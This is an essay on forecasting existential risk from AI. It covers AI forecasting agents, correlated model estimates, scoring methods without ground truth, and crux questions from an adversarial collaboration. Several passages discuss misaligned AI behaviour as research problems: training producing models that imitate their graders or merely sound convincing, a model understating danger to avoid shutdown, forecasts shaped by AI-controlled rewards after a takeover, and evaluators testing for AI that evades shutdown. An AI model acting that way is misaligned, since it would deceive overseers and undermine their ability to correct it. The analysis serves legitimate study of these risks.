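Developers can only train and select forecasting systems on questions with known answers, and nearly all of those resolve soon after they are asked. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) shows what separates good systems from better ones on such questions. The researchers, whose company FutureSearch builds AI forecasters, tested agents on 1,417 questions from October 2025 that had resolved by December. They gave the agents stored web pages so that they couldn't look up the outcomes.

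FutureSearch's own system had a Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.130 for the best agent that used a single model. Discussion of how it might be wrong was among the three most prominent features in 38% of its written explanations, compared with fewer than 10% of the other agents'. Part of this difference may be presentation, since FutureSearch gave its system's explanations a fixed structure. But unforeseen events matter more over 75 years than over two months, so agents that seldom consider them may do worse on the 75-year question.

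Human experts then reviewed 130 of the worst forecasts by the best single agent and found serious reasoning errors in 24. One kind of error was sticking to a base rate after something had disrupted the process that produced it. Like the tournament's no-change rule, this habit does little harm to accuracy on short-term questions, but it would make the estimated risk of an unprecedented danger too low.

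The agent also misjudged whether leaders would do what they said. It gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would hold a national strike of at least seven days, mainly because their union's president had promised "no going back". FutureSearch's system treated the promise as a bargaining tactic and gave 30%. No such strike took place. Some estimates of AI risk depend on the same kind of judgment, because companies and governments have made safety promises they may not keep.

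AI forecasters also lack the kind of data they use best when they estimate extinction risk. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters said that AI excels at subjects such as weather, sport and finance but struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse. *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. The system explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Extinction has no useful market price, so a system that relies on prices would have to use something else, most likely published opinions.

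AI forecasters have had difficulty predicting AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. One such surprise proves little, but it fits the pattern Todd found.

### Limits on extreme probabilities

Many developers of forecasting bots stop them from giving probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 contest and found that 38% of the prize winners set such limits. Winners who set them tended to score higher (correlation 0.48).

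Suppose a bot calculates a 0.01% chance for some event, but its builder has set a minimum of 1%. If the event doesn't happen, the minimum lowers the bot's log score by 0.01. If it does happen, the bot scores −4.6 instead of −9.2. The minimum raises the bot's average score if the event happens in more than about one in 460 such cases. A bot that occasionally misreads a question could easily be wrong that often, so the minimum is a sensible precaution, much like allowing for a flaw in a physicist's safety argument.

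With extinction, the same precaution removes the information a reader wants. The tournament superforecasters put the risk of extinction by AI before 2030 at one in a million, and the AI experts put it at 0.02%. A bot with a minimum forecast of 1% would report 1% whichever group it agreed with. That figure would reflect how often the bot misreads ordinary questions, not the risk of extinction.

AIRO's models gave 0.01% for an AI catastrophe within 12 months, so the institute evidently doesn't impose a 1% minimum on them. But a model could still learn to avoid very low probabilities if its developers train it on questions where extreme answers rarely score well. A reader who gets 1% from a model can test for this by asking about something far less likely, such as a large asteroid strike next year. If the answer is again 1%, the model probably isn't distinguishing between small risks.

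### Models that have read the same things

Agreement among many AI models is weaker evidence than it looks because of how they came to agree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%.

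Kauk doubts that the models reached this number independently. They mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations, and their training text may have included published answers to this question. They weren't simply repeating the researchers' median of 5%, but Hinton and others have made 10% a familiar figure. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones but didn't give higher estimates. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, so longer reasoning doesn't provide a second opinion.

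The value of extra models depends on how far their errors are shared. If *n* models are equally accurate and the correlation between any two models' errors is *ρ*, their average is as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. At a correlation of 0.8, AIRO's four models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and Kauk's 241 are worth only 1.25. Nobody can measure this correlation for extinction forecasts, because that would require knowing the errors. On short-term questions there is still something to gain from averaging. Liptay and colleagues found that the mean of four agents had a Brier score of 0.125, slightly better than the best single agent's 0.130.

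AIRO's models also search the same internet, where they can find Amodei's 25% estimate, the estimates of the institute's expert panel and, unless the institute blocks it, AIRO's own forecast from the week before. Several models may therefore move together towards a famous estimate that is wrong. Their rationales and source lists could help reveal this, but running the models again without access to anyone's estimate would be a better test.

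One of Kauk's results doesn't look like simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Perhaps the more expensive models better understand what AI can do, but they may also have been trained differently. Kauk doesn't treat the difference in estimates as evidence that the higher figure is more accurate.

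### Rewarding a forecast before the event

Training might not lead a model to forecast distant events as well as it could. Developers usually reward an answer soon after the model gives it. If the event is months away, they have to reward the answer for how good it looks, so the model may learn to sound convincing.

In April 2026, Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a remedy. Arun imagines a model in 2032 that forecasts brilliantly up to a month ahead. Asked on 7 August about an election on 7 November, it gives a polished answer that events soon contradict, because its training never rewarded accuracy over three months. Arun would break the forecast into monthly steps:

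1. On 7 August, developers ask the model what it will predict on 7 September about its October forecast.
2. On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast on 7 October, and reward the August answer for being close to this one.
3. On 7 October, they ask who will win, and reward the September answer in the same way.
4. After the election, they reward the October answer according to the result.

Suppose that in August the model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning, then 55% in September and 70% in October, and the candidate wins. A Brier-style penalty squares the difference between each forecast and the next, and between the October forecast and the result. The penalties are (0.60 − 0.55)² = 0.0025, (0.55 − 0.70)² = 0.0225 and (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. The best October forecast is the true probability of a win given the information the model has by then. The best September forecast is the expected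 October forecast, and the best August forecast is the expected September forecast. A model that maximizes only the next month's reward therefore does best by giving an honest three-month forecast.

The method resembles *temporal difference learning*, an established way of training AI in which later estimates serve as targets for earlier ones. If a model gives slightly optimistic answers and predicts that its later answers will also be optimistic, a small bias each month could build up into a large one over several years. Training should reduce this, because it penalises each biased answer for missing the next one. Arun proposes the method but gives no experimental evidence that it works.

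The result at the end is essential because without it, the model could give any numbers that agreed with one another. A chain that ends in 2050 would provide rewards from the first month, but none would be based on the actual result until 2050.

The problem is worse for a forecast of AI takeover, because AI systems might control the final reward after a takeover. A model that predicted this would give whatever answer it predicted those systems would reward, and the earlier forecasts would shift to match. Checking the forecast just before a takeover wouldn't solve this, since rewards given shortly afterwards could still influence the last answer. Arun suggests using the method mainly for events that resolve well before any takeover, including early signs such as failures in the systems that keep AI under control.

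After an extinction, nobody would be left to give the final reward, so the best last answer is a probability of zero, and every earlier answer would be zero too.

A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. In another of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will stay cautious for the next six months. The model predicts a race, so each company decides that caution is pointless and speeds up. The model is then rewarded for a correct forecast, even though the forecast caused the race.

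### Whether training can guarantee honest answers

Recursive forecasting relies on a result that eventually arrives. The more general problem is how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers can't observe. Researchers call this *eliciting latent knowledge*. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee honest reporting.

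One example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. Both rules would get perfect scores in training. They would give different answers only later, on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

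The proof has three main assumptions: developers reward answers that match an evaluator's best guess, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and the training method does not favor any one agent over another if both perform perfectly in training. Under these conditions, training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator rather than one that answers honestly. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn their pattern, imitation is certain because it is the only way to get the best score.

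The main theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong. It also doesn't cover methods that favour honest agents by looking inside the model, which Friedl and colleagues hope others will develop. They also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may not hold for very advanced AI.

People who grade a model's forecasts for 2100 can only compare them with their own opinions, so a model that imitates its graders would give the estimate they find reasonable. The cluster around 10% in Kauk's survey fits this explanation, but it could also come from honest estimates based on the same arguments in the models' training data. The answers alone can't show which explanation is right.

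Even a guarantee of honesty in this sense wouldn't reveal a model's p(doom). In the proof, an answer is honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability. If a model is asked whether humanity will be extinct by 2050, "no" is therefore an honest answer whether the model puts the chance at 0.1% or 40%.

### Who has a stake in the answer

AI companies could gain from low estimates of AI risk, which weaken the case for regulation. High estimates might also help them, by making their products seem powerful or by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Training a model to sound reassuring or responsible could change its answers about AI even if the company doesn't intend it. Some people also worry that a model might have learned goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, and would understate the danger to protect those goals.

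There is little evidence of such a bias so far. Kauk found that models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, with odds 25% higher, enough to turn an estimate of 10% into about 12%. That could reflect commercial or political pressure, but different training text would explain it just as well. AIRO's results don't show a simple company effect either. Anthropic makes Opus 5, which gave by far the lowest estimate for 2050, but it also makes Fable 5.1, whose estimate must have been much closer to those of OpenAI's models. However, all four models come from two companies whose products they are assessing, and adding models from other developers would make a shared bias easier to spot.

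The most direct test for bias is to score the model's forecasts of smaller losses. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated AI incidents, and 12 of them happen. If its forecasts were well calibrated, 12 or more would happen only about 0.3% of the time, so the model has almost certainly been underestimating these incidents. If it underestimates floods and industrial accidents by as much, it is a poor forecaster of disasters in general. An error that appears only for AI would suggest bias, though it could also mean that AI is harder to predict.

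Researchers can also test for bias without waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs. They could ask a model about the danger from its own developer's systems and from a rival's, using descriptions that differ only in the name. They could tell it that a high estimate will lead to its shutdown, or to more funding for its developer, and check whether its estimate changes. They could also compare versions of a model from before and after the training that shapes its behavior and values or, as Kauk suggests, train a model on data that excludes published estimates.

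If irrelevant details like these change the model's estimate, the estimate deserves less trust. The change wouldn't show what the right number is, since the version that gives the higher estimate may be biased too.

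## Scoring forecasters against each other instead of against events

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 against the outcome in time to inform decisions, but comparing it with other people's forecasts takes only a few days. Several methods base forecasters' pay on that comparison and are designed so that careful, honest answers should earn the most. In 2022 Karger and colleagues called this a "silver-standard" measure and advised trusting it only where it makes estimates less erratic or less biased, or helps predict events whose outcomes can be checked.

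### Predicting the other group's median

*Reciprocal scoring* works like this:

1. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. They ask both groups the same question, such as the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100.
3. Each forecaster tries to predict the median answer of the other group.
4. The smaller the squared gap between a forecaster's answer and that median, the more the organisers pay.

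The hope is that the truth will be the natural meeting point for forecasters who can't communicate. They might all choose the answer that the evidence best supports, just as strangers who have to find each other in a city, without having agreed on a place, might all go to the main station.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) shows how scoring forecasters against each other could fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers can be stable. If two of them settle on 0, for example, the third loses the prize by saying anything else. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too, and 500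 million becomes the only stable answer.

This solution assumes that everyone who thinks carefully about a question reaches the same answer. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did think carefully, and their estimates of the risk of extinction by AI still differed eightfold. If Anna could be either an expert or a superforecaster, Bob has to guess which she is.

### Two experiments

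Karger and colleagues first tested whether reciprocal scoring makes people less accurate on questions that do resolve. In early June 2021 they asked people from a paid survey site to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in New York, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They assigned participants at random to three groups, which had 1,284 people in total after exclusions. One group (423 people) competed for prizes based on what happened. Another (428) competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third (433) knew that accuracy wouldn't count.

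The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the unscored group's average. Lower is better.

| Group | Best guesses | Five points across the range |
|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scored groups made almost equally accurate best guesses, and both beat the unscored group. The group scored on outcomes did slightly better on the second measure (*p* = 0.03). But that measure adds up the squared distances from the outcome to all five points, so it favours narrow ranges even when a wide one would better reflect the forecaster's uncertainty. The group scored on outcomes typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two, which may explain some of its lead.

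The participants were trying to match a panel known for accuracy, not each other, on questions about the next few weeks, and their instructions said that being accurate was the best way to do it. The result supports reciprocal scoring where such a panel exists. One may not exist for extinction, because superforecasters earned their record on much more likely events. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers see statistical reasons to expect the benefit of selecting and training superforecasters to shrink towards zero as events get rarer.

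The other experiment used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody can resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid that year and the next. They made one forecast for the country's current course and others for 13 policies or combinations of policies, such as a national mask mandate. Their bonuses depended on how close their forecasts came to the other team's median. The two teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020.

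Nobody can check the policy estimates, but the forecasts of deaths on the country's current course were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year. Karger and colleagues had no comparison team that they scored on outcomes, so the scoring method may not have caused the errors. But nobody could have told from the teams' agreement about policies that both might be badly wrong about the pandemic.

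Forecasters can also agree because they relied on the same source. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that forecasters could match later research on Covid policies by finding the best paper and reporting its results. Two teams could match each other in the same way, and on extinction risk both could rely on a famous estimate such as Hinton's.

### Who predicted the others best

The tournament asked participants to give their own estimates and to predict other people's estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who made more accurate predictions of other people's estimates tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk.

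If predicting people and predicting events take the same skill, this result favours the low estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute later found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of risk. That finding does not support the idea that more accurate forecasters give lower estimates, but the comparison was too weak to rule it out.

The same pattern could appear among people with no skill. Suppose 60 participants put the risk at 0.4%, 40 put it at 3%, and everyone assumes that the others think as they do. The median is 0.4%, so the less worried participants predict it exactly and the more worried ones miss by 2.6 percentage points. In the tournament, the less worried superforecasters were the larger group, and Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts, as they would if they were projecting their own views.

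Conformity is possible too. People who paid close attention to their teammates would have predicted their teammates' estimates better, and may also have moved their own estimates towards them. If most of their teammates gave low estimates, that would have meant lowering their own.

Scoring people separately on how well they predict the estimates of the worried and the unworried can help distinguish skill from projection. Someone who projects their own view will predict one group well and the other badly, while a skilled judge of people should predict both well. Until projection is ruled out, the result is only weak evidence for low estimates.

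### A median of 1% when the evidence supports 10%

Suppose a panel's median estimate of the probability of some catastrophe is 1%, but the evidence, properly weighed, supports 10%, and one forecaster answers 10%. The table shows the average penalty for each answer if graders could score it against outcomes over many such cases, and the penalty under reciprocal scoring.

| Answer | Brier score, if the chance is 10% | Squared gap from the panel's median |
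|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0981 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0081 |

Scoring against outcomes would favour the dissenter by 0.0081. Reciprocal scoring favours the majority by exactly the same amount.

A dissenter who sees this coming has a reason to report something else. In a model by Karger and colleagues, forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about the prize. If *α* and *π* are the weights they give to each, their best report is

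(*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected group average) / (*α* + *π*).

The model assumes that each forecaster has one unbiased clue and expects the group to agree with them on average. Their own estimate then equals the one they expect from the group, so they do best by reporting it honestly. But someone who believes the risk is 10%, expects the group to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about reporting their own belief should report 3.25%.

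The whole panel can even give an answer that none of its members believes. If everyone privately thinks the risk is 10% but expects the others to repeat a well-known survey result of 1%, they will all say 1% and all get perfect scores.

Of the 19 forecasters in the Covid experiment who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes didn't. Those seven put the average difference between their answers and their beliefs at only 15%. The most common reason was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Four forecasters suspected the other group of bias, and three thought they had information the others lacked.

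Karger and colleagues address the problem of private information by using large teams. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has read the article can therefore expect the other team to know about it. This works for facts that people accept once they find them, but the two sides of the AI dispute have mostly read the same arguments and disagree about how convincing they are.

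In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues address bias by recruiting only people with strong records, since a forecaster rarely gains by betting that accurate forecasters will be wrong. Astral Codex Ten adds that the forecasters must also know that the others are good, because a strong forecaster who expects weak answers will give a weak answer too. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinction that could provide this assurance. Karger and colleagues also accept that teams that agree may only share a misconception.

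### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method in 2004 that can reward a minority. Under his *Bayesian truth serum*, people give their own answer and also predict what share of the group will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a type of average (the geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. A second part of the score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

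Suppose 30 members of a panel of 100 say that the risk is 10%, the other 70 say 1%, and everyone predicted that only 20 would say 10%. Each member of the minority scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and each member of the majority scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. Under reciprocal scoring, the minority would have scored lower than the majority.

The method encourages honesty because people's own views are evidence about what others think. Imagine that the evidence on AI is either alarming, in which case 60% of experts who study it conclude that the risk is 10%, or reassuring, in which case only 20% do. The rest conclude that it is 1%. Before studying it, everyone considers the two cases equally likely. An expert who arrives at 10% should then think it 75% likely that the evidence is alarming, and expect half the panel to agree. An expert who arrives at 1% should expect only a third of the panel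 to say 10%. If everyone answers honestly, these are the scores:

| Answer | If the evidence is alarming | If it is reassuring | Expected by someone who believes 10% | Expected by someone who believes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10%" | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| "1%" | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Each expert expects to do better by telling the truth, including those who think they may be in the minority.

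Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members start with the same probabilities and use Bayes' rule to learn from their own opinions. Members with different opinions must also expect different answers from the group. These are strong requirements, though later researchers have relaxed some of them. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made people answer online surveys more honestly.

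However, experts who report their beliefs truthfully could still all be wrong if the evidence misled them in the same direction. In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which often works when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also expect many others to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more common than predicted.

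Extinction risk probably does not work like this. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how many people agreed with them, which would make high estimates less common than predicted and lower their score. Those participants could have been wrong about the risk, but they could also have been right about it and misjudged only their colleagues' views.

### Markets that settle on a late trader's report

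In reciprocal scoring, a dissenter has no chance to persuade the people whose answers determine the score. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which traders can learn from each other. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report a probability of their own. After each report there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The final trader's probability, *r*, then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the market's probability from *a* to *b* earns

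*r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

In an ordinary market with log scoring, *r* would be 1 or 0, depending on what happened.

The final trader has seen everyone else's forecasts and should therefore be the best informed. Nobody knows who will be last until the market closes, so the final trader can't exploit that position. The organisers pay the last few traders a flat fee, because a trader near the end could influence the final report too easily.

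Suppose the market stands at 1% and the dissenter moves it to 10%. If the final trader agrees, the dissenter earns 0.144. If the final trader goes back to 1%, the dissenter loses 0.071. The dissenter can therefore expect to gain from moving to 10% if they think there is at least a one-in-three chance of persuading later traders. With exactly that chance, they would expect to gain more by moving only to 4%, the average of the final trader's two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities. A persuasive dissenter does better here than under reciprocal scoring, but one who persuades nobody still loses.

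Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders are rational, care only about their expected payment, and start with the same probabilities. It also assumes that each trader has some private information, and that the errors in this information are independent between traders.

The last condition is very hard to meet for extinction. Suppose each trader has a private clue that points to the right answer 72% of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a bound by which 38 later traders are enough to bring the final report a trader expects within one percentage point of that trader's own estimate. Many estimates of extinction risk are below 1%, so we might want the difference to be within a tenth of a point, which takes 60 later traders. But 60 independent clues of that quality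 would typically favour the right answer by tens of billions to one, so the final trader would be almost certain whether humanity was going to die out. Fewer traders might be enough, since the bound covers the worst case. Even so, the final report is a good substitute for the truth only if the traders together know a great deal, and they probably don't know that much about extinction.

Other assumptions look doubtful too. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises the concern that the method needs traders who don't care about the outcome and forecasts that don't affect it. Someone who wants stricter rules for AI might accept a loss to push up a number that politicians will see. The paper also suggests that such a market would be hard to run without controlling who can join. Otherwise, one person might open many accounts and would then have a good chance of being the final trader.

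*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) questions whether self-resolving markets, which settle bets at their own prices, would work, because a price that isn't tied to an outcome resembles a bubble. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which was right 75% of the time. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the bets at the final prices. This is weak evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected to be paid based on the results and so had the usual reasons to be accurate.

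Traders in a self-resolving market could also all repeat the current price. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that these traders would earn nothing, because the market pays only for changing the price, so honest trading is more attractive. They also say that related methods have been tested only a few times, with mixed results, and that their own design needs a test with real traders most of all.

### Copies of one model

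AI forecasters would be cheap to recruit for any of these methods, but copies of one model can predict each other's answers without any information about the world. If two groups of copies take part in reciprocal scoring, each copy can submit its own estimate as its prediction of the other group's. If the model always gives 1%, every copy gets a perfect score, as it would if the model always gave 50%.

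A model's answers often vary between runs, but a copy of the model could learn to predict that variation too. Suppose 30% of copies give an estimate of 10%, the rest give 1%, and every copy predicts these shares correctly. Each answer's actual share then equals its predicted share, so both answers score ln(1), or zero, on the first part of Bayesian truth serum. That part therefore does not reward an honest answer over a random one.

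Besides failing to reward honesty, a self-resolving market could reward extreme forecasts. Suppose it opens at 5% and every copy of a model reports 1%. The first copy earns 0.025 for moving the price, and the rest earn nothing. If they had all reported 20% instead, the first copy would have earned 0.14. When the final trader is certain to agree, a bigger move always earns more, whatever the evidence. Developers who used this payment as a training reward could therefore teach a model to give extreme forecasts.

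Models from different developers would be harder to predict, but they have learned from much the same text and may share the same errors. Organisers could also give each copy of a model different documents, which would make the copies' evidence more independent. But if the model tends to underrate a certain kind of danger, every copy will still underrate it.

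## Finding near-term questions that separate the rival estimates

People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 may also disagree about what will happen by 2030, and the disagreement about 2030 can be settled within their lifetimes. A near-term question is *diagnostic* if the two sides give different probabilities for the answer and the answer would change their estimates of catastrophe risk. Forecasters often call such questions *cruxes*.

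### What one warning sign can do

Take the concerned experts' 20% and the sceptical forecasters' 0.12%. Suppose both groups agree that a certain warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030 if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The Bayes factor is then 5, and Bayes' rule multiplies each group's odds by it:

concerned: (0.2 / 0.8) × 5 = 1.25, or about 56%

sceptical: (0.0012 / 0.9988) × 5 ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%.

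If the sign appears, both groups become more worried, but the concerned group's odds are still about 200 times the sceptics', and the gap between their estimates grows from 20 to 55 percentage points. If it doesn't appear, the concerned group's estimate falls to 12% and the sceptics' to 0.07%.

If both sides accept the same Bayes factor, the ratio between their odds stays the same, because both are multiplied by the same number. The sceptics would need more than three independent signs of this strength to reach 20%, and by then the concerned group would be at about 98%. A warning sign brings their odds closer only if the sceptics treat it as stronger evidence than the concerned group does. For example, a sceptic who gave the sign only a 0.5% chance of appearing in a safe world would have a Bayes factor of 100 and would move from 0.12% to about 11%.

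The answer also helps an onlooker judge the two groups. On the original assumptions, the concerned group should give the sign an 18% chance of appearing and the sceptics 10%. If the sign appeared, that would favour the concerned group by 1.8 to 1, and if it didn't, that would favour the sceptics by 1.1 to 1.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The 20% and 0.12% come from an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change each of their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone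 from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions.

Other accounts of the project give the estimates as 25% and 0.1%, which were the medians at the start. The medians at the end were 20% and 0.12%. The change is poor evidence that the groups persuaded each other. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Estimates also varied widely within each group. At the end, the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

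The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly. Apart from extinction, the definition covered only a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless might not count. One participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers of that kind.

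These are the median forecasts for six of the questions. The last two columns give the estimated probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer is yes and if it is no.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Concerned estimate, yes / no | Sceptical estimate, yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
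| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
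| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row need not fit together as one person's would.

The first question did the most to bring the groups together. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project will find all three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, widening the gap. If they don't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would barely change.

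When the two outcomes are weighted by a blend of the pair's forecasts, the expected gap of 22.7 percentage points shrinks by about one point. The project's measure of disagreement, which uses log scores, falls by about 5%. Even this small reduction depends on nothing alarming being found, because a few more years of progress without these abilities would reassure Yael.

The question about alignment researchers is one of the most informative for the concerned group, but it would probably widen the gap between the two groups' estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it wouldn't change their estimates at all if those researchers became less worried. The sceptics' own most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Perhaps each group expects people it trusts to change their minds only for good reasons. But the superforecaster question is an awkward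 crux, because the sceptics are partly waiting to see what people like themselves will think.

### What the disagreement rests on

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end of the project, each group could summarize the other's main arguments fairly well. The sceptics did leave out at least one of the concerned group's arguments, that many things must go right for humanity to survive, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project.

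The median estimates were still 32% and 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, so the disagreement isn't mainly about whether a few people would survive, either.

The groups also agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that people would decide not to deploy some systems. They also saw no good reason to think that an AI's goals would lead it to kill everyone.

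The two groups' estimates are much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI that includes extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, although this wider set of outcomes includes disasters far milder than extinction.

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the groups differ more deeply in what they accept as evidence. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. In the comments on the summary, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever kind of argument they prefer. Another replied that long arguments about the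 future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. I think that reply gives too much weight to records on short-term questions.

### Building questions from interviews

The *conditional-trees* method is a more systematic way to look for cruxes. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. An interview went roughly like this:

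1. The interviewee estimates the chance of extinction.
2. They name an event, perhaps by 2030, that has at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot.
3. They assume it has happened and estimate the chance of extinction again.
4. They repeat the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, each time assuming that the earlier events have happened.

The result is a branching diagram with an estimate of extinction risk at the end of each path. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules, then used quick forecasts to choose a smaller set for closer study.

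They ranked questions by *value of information*, the improvement in log score that a forecaster expects from learning the answer. Let *p* be the current estimate of extinction, *c* the chance of a yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the estimates after a yes and a no. The value is

*c* × *D*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*p*₀, *p*),

where *D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

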